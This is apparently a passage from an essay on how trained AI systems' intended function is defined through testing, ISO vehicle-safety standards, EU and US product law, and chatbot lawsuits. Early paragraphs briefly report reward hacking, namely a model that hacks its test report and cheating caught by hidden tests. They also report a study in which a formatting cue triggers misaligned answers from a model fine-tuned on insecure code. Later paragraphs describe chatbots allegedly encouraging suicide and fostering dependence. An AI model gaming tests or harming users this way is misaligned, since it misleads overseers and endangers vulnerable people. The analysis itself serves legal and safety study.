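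Someone who takes the training signal as the standard would test a model by computing the same reward in new situations, such as levels with the coin moved. This finds only faults that arise at the learning step. It would miss the flipped-reward model, which the faulty code would have scored highly, and a hacked test report, which would look like success. Wichers and colleagues detected cheating because their hidden tests were better than the visible one, but judging those tests better required relying on what the programs were supposed to do, which the visible test did not determine.

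Testers who reject training history as a standard can still use it to decide what to test. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of one fifth insecure code and four fifths ordinary helpful conversation. On standard questions, such as how to make money quickly, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when they asked it to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the insecure training examples.

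If one ordinary request in a thousand contained such a cue, the cue would lead to a misaligned answer about once in 4,500 requests. A random sample of 800 requests would probably contain no such answers. Dubiński and colleagues think that someone who doesn't know what the misaligned training data looked like is unlikely to guess the cues. An outside tester with only the document would therefore be at a serious disadvantage.

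If endorsement is the standard, testing has to involve the people affected, and it matters which people are asked and what they know. In the sentiment experiment, even the researchers agreed with each other on the best of four continuations only 62% of the time, and a researcher and a labeller agreed 44% of the time, where chance would give 25%. The live test of GPT-4o showed that users may approve of an answer without knowing what is wrong with it. A better test would tell users how the system had won their approval and ask them again later, and would include affected people who don't use the system.

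People can also report harms that nobody thought to put in a test. Ziegler and colleagues suggested borrowing Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production. With a similar mechanism, a labeller could have stopped the flipped-reward model's training while the researchers slept.

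## How engineering standards and the law define intended function

Car makers, regulators and judges already have to decide whether a trained system has failed at its job, and they use written definitions to do so. Most of these definitions start with the maker's stated intention, but few rely on it alone, because a maker can intend something dangerous or describe a system's job so narrowly that almost nothing counts as a failure.

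### Malfunction as a departure from design

The best known of the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) safety standards for electronics in road vehicles is ISO 26262, whose vocabulary appears in *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). It deals with hazards that arise from malfunctioning behaviour, which it defines as "failure or unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent" (quoted in Koopman and Widen, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024).

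This approach is intentionalism in engineering terms. A cracked sensor and a programmer's mistake both count as sources of malfunction because either can make the car do something its designers didn't intend. Koopman and Widen point out that the approach assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent.

That assumption can fail. One developer programmed its driving automation to roll illegally through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The cars did what the developer intended, so under ISO 26262 nothing had malfunctioned. The US road safety regulator still treated the behaviour as a safety defect, and a recall followed.

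### Harm with nothing broken

A second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers the cases that the first leaves out. Its introduction states that ISO 26262 assumes the intended functionality is safe. A car can be free of every fault that ISO 26262 addresses and still behave dangerously because it perceives its surroundings badly or handles unusual weather poorly. The introduction adds that this matters especially for systems that use machine learning.

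In its list of definitions, ISO (2022) equates the intended functionality with the "specified functionality", so this standard also starts from the developer. It then recognises two ways in which harm can arise with nothing broken:

- An *insufficiency of specification* is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. For example, nobody fully specified the distance that a cruise control should keep, and the car follows too closely.
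- A *performance insufficiency* is a limit on what the technology can do that contributes to hazardous behaviour. For example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes hard on a motorway.

Each does harm only when a triggering condition occurs, such as the circumstances in which that sign looks like a car.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) applies the distinction to an object detector, the trained component that finds people and vehicles in sensor data. The specification is insufficient if the developer sets a detection range too short for the roads in question, while the detector's performance is insufficient if it misses obstacles too often.

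In a made-up example, a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), takes one second to start braking, and then slows by 7.5 metres per second every second. It covers 30 metres before it brakes and 30² ÷ (2 × 7.5) = 60 metres while braking, so it needs 90 metres to stop. If the developer specified a detector that finds pedestrians at 80 metres, a detector that did this perfectly would pass every test against the specification, but the car would still hit a pedestrian at about 44 km/h.

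Now suppose the developer specified 100 metres, and the detector finds 98% of walking adults at that distance but only 70% of people in wheelchairs, because few wheelchairs appeared in the training images. The specification is adequate and the performance isn't. The detector's possible failures then fall into these categories:

| What goes wrong | Category | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A memory error scrambles the detector's weights | Malfunction | ISO 26262 |
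| The specified range is 80 metres where the car needs 90 | Insufficiency of specification | ISO 21448 |
| The detector misses people in wheelchairs at 100 metres | Performance insufficiency | ISO 21448 |
| A driver switches on a motorway system in a town | Foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448 |

The wheelchair case is harder to classify than the table suggests. If the developer never wrote down what counts as a pedestrian and relied on the training images instead, one could equally say that the specification had a gap. The same dispute arises over whether the hospital's lopsided archive was a misspecification. ISO allows that requirements can be part of a specification even if they are outside the document an organisation calls by that name, but this doesn't settle whether a folder of images is a requirement. Either way, the standard requires the engineer to deal with the risk.

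ISO also acknowledges that one could call these insufficiencies systematic faults, the category ISO 26262 uses for faults such as software bugs. ISO separates them mainly because the remedies differ. A faulty memory chip needs replacing, whereas a detector that misses wheelchairs needs better data, another sensor or a narrower task.

### Who decides what is dangerous

The developer intended a range of 80 metres, so that intention can't explain why 80 metres is insufficient. The standard has to come from elsewhere, and ISO takes it from unreasonable risk, which is risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". So the developer determines what the car is for, within a limit that society sets on how much danger it may cause. Society's setting of that limit resembles reflective endorsement.

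*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticizes the standard's definitions as circular. The standard explains hazardous behaviour in terms of functional insufficiencies, its term for both kinds of insufficiency, but defines a functional insufficiency as something that contributes to hazardous behaviour. The criticism is fair. Oddly, under the standard, a detector known to miss three wheelchairs in ten has only a "potential" functional insufficiency until engineers establish that this can contribute to hazardous behaviour. The wording is a nuisance for engineers, but it matters more for a theory of function, because the standard measures a detector by the harm it could lead to, and a detector can do its job badly without endangering anyone.

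ISO accounts for how people use a system through the concept of misuse, which it defines as "usage in a way not intended by the manufacturer or the service provider". Developers have to plan for misuse that they could reasonably foresee, but the standard doesn't cover deliberate abuse. If a system needs the driver to watch the road, and drivers predictably fall asleep, then failing to notice a sleeping driver can itself be a functional insufficiency. Under a similar rule, the hospital's developer couldn't just answer that the tool was never meant for the general ward. Wards in the same building often borrow each other's software, and the developer could have shown a warning when an unfamiliar sender appeared.

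When testing reveals too much risk, the developer may change the specification instead of the system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety argument for a trained system that brakes for pedestrians, says the process then calls for a "functional modification" with updated requirements. If the detector fails in heavy snow, the developer might declare that the car is only for roads without heavy snow. Turner's test gives reason to distrust a specification that developers revise to fit the machine, but this revision does some good if somebody enforces it and cars stay out of heavy snow. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless car has to enforce such limits itself, by refusing a trip or by responding safely if snow starts mid-trip.

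They also doubt that crashes are the right thing to count. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis got in its way. Robotaxis that obstruct emergency crews have often done what their developers intended, which is to stop when they can't handle a situation and stopping seems safest. The firefighters had neither bought nor ridden in the cars, and a standard based only on design intent and collisions gives them little basis for complaint.

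### A standard for AI in vehicles

In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which concentrates on machine learning. According to its introduction, it keeps the division between the two older standards, extending ISO 26262 to cover malfunctioning behaviour of an AI system and ISO 21448 to cover functional insufficiencies. It also covers systems that ISO 21448 leaves out because they don't need to perceive traffic, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its own performance.

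The new document has a long clause on training data, with separate steps for setting requirements on a dataset, designing it and verifying it. The standard thus covers selection history at length, but as something for engineers to control. If what training favoured fixed what the detector is supposed to do, nobody could hold the dataset to a requirement, because the requirement would come from the dataset itself. An annex also discusses how to identify "software units" inside a neural network, which suggests that trained systems fit awkwardly under rules designed for hand-written code.

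### When the stated function is itself the problem

The ISO standards assume a developer who is trying to build something possible. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) examined products for which that assumption often fails. They first tried to define when an AI product works, considering three definitions, and found each inadequate. Fitness for the intended use doesn't help when that use is impossible. Meeting the seller's claims isn't enough, because the seller may have chosen a specification that doesn't solve the buyer's problem. Meeting the expectations of everyone affected is too broad a test, because it covers nearly every ethical complaint about AI, including ones unrelated to whether the product works.

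So they classified failures instead. They started from a public collection of more than 800 incidents and controversies, kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a supposedly AI-based or data-driven technology had failed and reportedly done harm, and sorted them by cause in repeated rounds of tagging. The result has four families:

| Family | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible; practically impossible |
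| Engineering failures | Design; implementation; missing safety features |
| Failures after release | Lack of robustness; attacks; unanticipated interactions |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities; misrepresented capabilities |

In the first and last families, the problem is the product's stated purpose. The first family includes systems that claim to read a person's character from a photograph of their face. The pixels have no plausible connection to character, so no amount of engineering will help. Like the predictor of staff illness, such a system is sold for a phantom function. A developer who holds it to its specification will keep finding that it falls short and may keep looking for a bug.

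The taxonomy shows that wrong statements of function are a recurring failure, but it can't show how common they are among AI products, because it draws on cases that became public after something went wrong and omits impossible products that nobody has challenged. Raji and colleagues do show that buyers can accept sellers' claims despite very poor evidence. New York's transport authority went ahead with a face recognition programme after a trial with a reported error rate of 100%. In Michigan, a system for detecting benefit fraud falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One of the people it accused, Brian Russell, went bankrupt before the state cleared him two years later.

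### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates systems largely by what they are for. It defines the intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", where the provider is roughly the developer or the company that sells the system under its own name. Under the definition, this is the use the provider specifies in the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and its promotional and sales materials and statements.

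A salesman's promise can therefore count for much more than an intention the developer never stated. If the manual for the hospital's tool restricted it to intensive care but the brochure showed a nurse using it on a general ward, the brochure would also be evidence of the intended purpose. Relying on public statements fixes a weakness of ordinary intentionalism, in which only the developer knows for certain what she meant. It also fits De Ridder's idea that users are entitled to rely on what designers tell them.

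The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of intended use. Many systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school are high-risk, and in most of these areas a system counts as high-risk because of its intended purpose, whatever else it could do.

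A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a system in its work, can change that purpose. For example, a firm might use a chatbot sold for drafting letters to rank job applicants. If the new purpose makes the system high-risk, the Act treats the firm as the provider and gives it the provider's duties. The original provider must then cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. This in effect settles Dennett's case of the coin machine moved to Panama, by making whoever moves the machine responsible for its new use. A hospital that puts the chatbot into service for triage gives it a new legal purpose, whereas a nurse who tries it once on her own messages does not.

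The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models partly by what they could do, rather than by their intended function alone. It defines such a model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform many distinct tasks. The provider must still document the tasks the model is intended to perform and the kinds of system into which others can build it. But the heaviest duties apply to models whose capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm, whatever their providers say they are for.

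The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Those for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety rules already cover, such as machinery and medical devices.

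### What the public may expect

The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets rules for compensating people harmed by defective products. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts are to judge this by what the public at large may expect, so neither the maker's intention nor the injured person's own expectations determines whether a product is defective.

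The maker's words still have some influence, since a court must consider how the company presented the product and what the instructions said. The court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use and the specific needs of the people the product is meant for. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, the court takes any failure to do so into account. A patient injured because the hospital's tool missed a message might use this point if the court agreed that the tool's purpose was to catch emergencies.

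Under the Directive, a court must take account of a product's ability to continue to learn or acquire new features after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. So a manufacturer has a poor defence if it argues that it never intended the behaviour or that training produced it.

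Under the rules on evidence, a court must presume that a product was defective if the injured person shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The defendant can rebut this presumption. The rule helps claimants who can't inspect a model's weights, and it will probably help most in cases like a delivery robot driving into a wall. If a chatbot has calmly and fluently encouraged a delusion, the parties may well disagree about whether it obviously malfunctioned, and the rule doesn't specify which theory of function settles that question.

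The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property and loss of data. A company can't use it to claim compensation just because a model it bought doesn't work. The hospital would have to sue the illness predictor's maker for breach of contract, and the standard would again be what the seller promised.

### Manufacturing and design defects in US law

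American product liability law varies by state, but many courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1998. It separates three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design", even if the maker took every possible care. A design is defective when the maker could have reduced foreseeable risks by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The third kind is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings. Some states, including California, also let a claimant prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

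A bottle that explodes because of a flaw in its glass has a manufacturing defect. If every bottle in the range explodes in warm weather, the defect is in the design. A chatbot that has learned to encourage self-harm is hard to classify because it seems to fit both descriptions. The developer did not intend this behavior and may have published a document that forbids it, so the chatbot departs from the intended design. But every copy has the same weights, produced by the training that the developer set up.

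Whether a model's misbehaviour is a manufacturing defect or a design defect depends on what counts as the design. If the design is the published specification, almost any learned misbehaviour is a manufacturing defect, and the developer is liable however careful it was. If the design is the architecture, the data and the reward, the released model usually matches it, and the claimant has to argue that the design itself is defective. A corrupted download is a manufacturing defect on either view. OpenAI's flipped reward comes close to being a manufacturing defect, since the team did not mean to run the code that ran, although an identical mistake in every copy looks more like a design defect to a lawyer.

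Most learned misbehaviour seems better classed as a design defect. A chatbot's specification states results, not how to achieve them, and lawyers wouldn't normally call a sentence like "the car should be safe" a car's design. Treating the specification as the design would penalise developers for publishing demanding ones, since a company that promised less would depart from its design less often. The test for a design defect is also useful for assessing training, because it depends on whether the developer could reasonably have trained or equipped the system differently. In CoinRun, an obvious alternative was to move the coin in a few of the training levels. For a large language model, the claimant might point to another reward signal, a filter, an age check or a rule that ends certain conversations.

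Proving that an alternative would have worked can be hard, because retraining a large model to find out could cost more than the claim is worth, and changes to training can have unpredictable effects. The *Restatement* lets a court infer a defect without this proof, and without saying which kind of defect it was, when the accident is of a sort that ordinarily happens because of a defect and other causes are unlikely. A car that accelerates by itself is a typical example, but courts have less experience of what ordinarily happens with chatbots.

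### Chatbots in court

The early cases have focused on whether a chatbot is a product and what its makers told people, more than on how the model came to misbehave. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

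That line between the app and its expressions is hard to draw for a trained model. A missing age check is plainly a design choice. A tendency to flatter users or deepen their attachment appears only in what the model writes, but it comes from training just as the app's other features come from its code. The court ruled only that the claims could proceed, and in January 2026 the parties told it that they had agreed to settle, so the case produced no verdict on whether the app was defective.

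In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in a California court over GPT-4o. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that the model encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI designed it in a way that fostered dependence. Their claims include defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had misused it by breaking its terms of use, which barred under-18s from using it without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm.

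The defence relies on the developer's statement of what ChatGPT is for. Such a statement is rarely enough by itself under American product law, the ISO standards or the EU's rules, because makers generally have to account for misuse they could foresee.

Sometimes a warning does protect the developer. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users about such errors and the journalist had good reason not to believe the answer. But in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada, whose website chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. The tribunal disagreed, and held that the customer had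 been entitled to rely on the answer even though another page of the same website stated the rule correctly.
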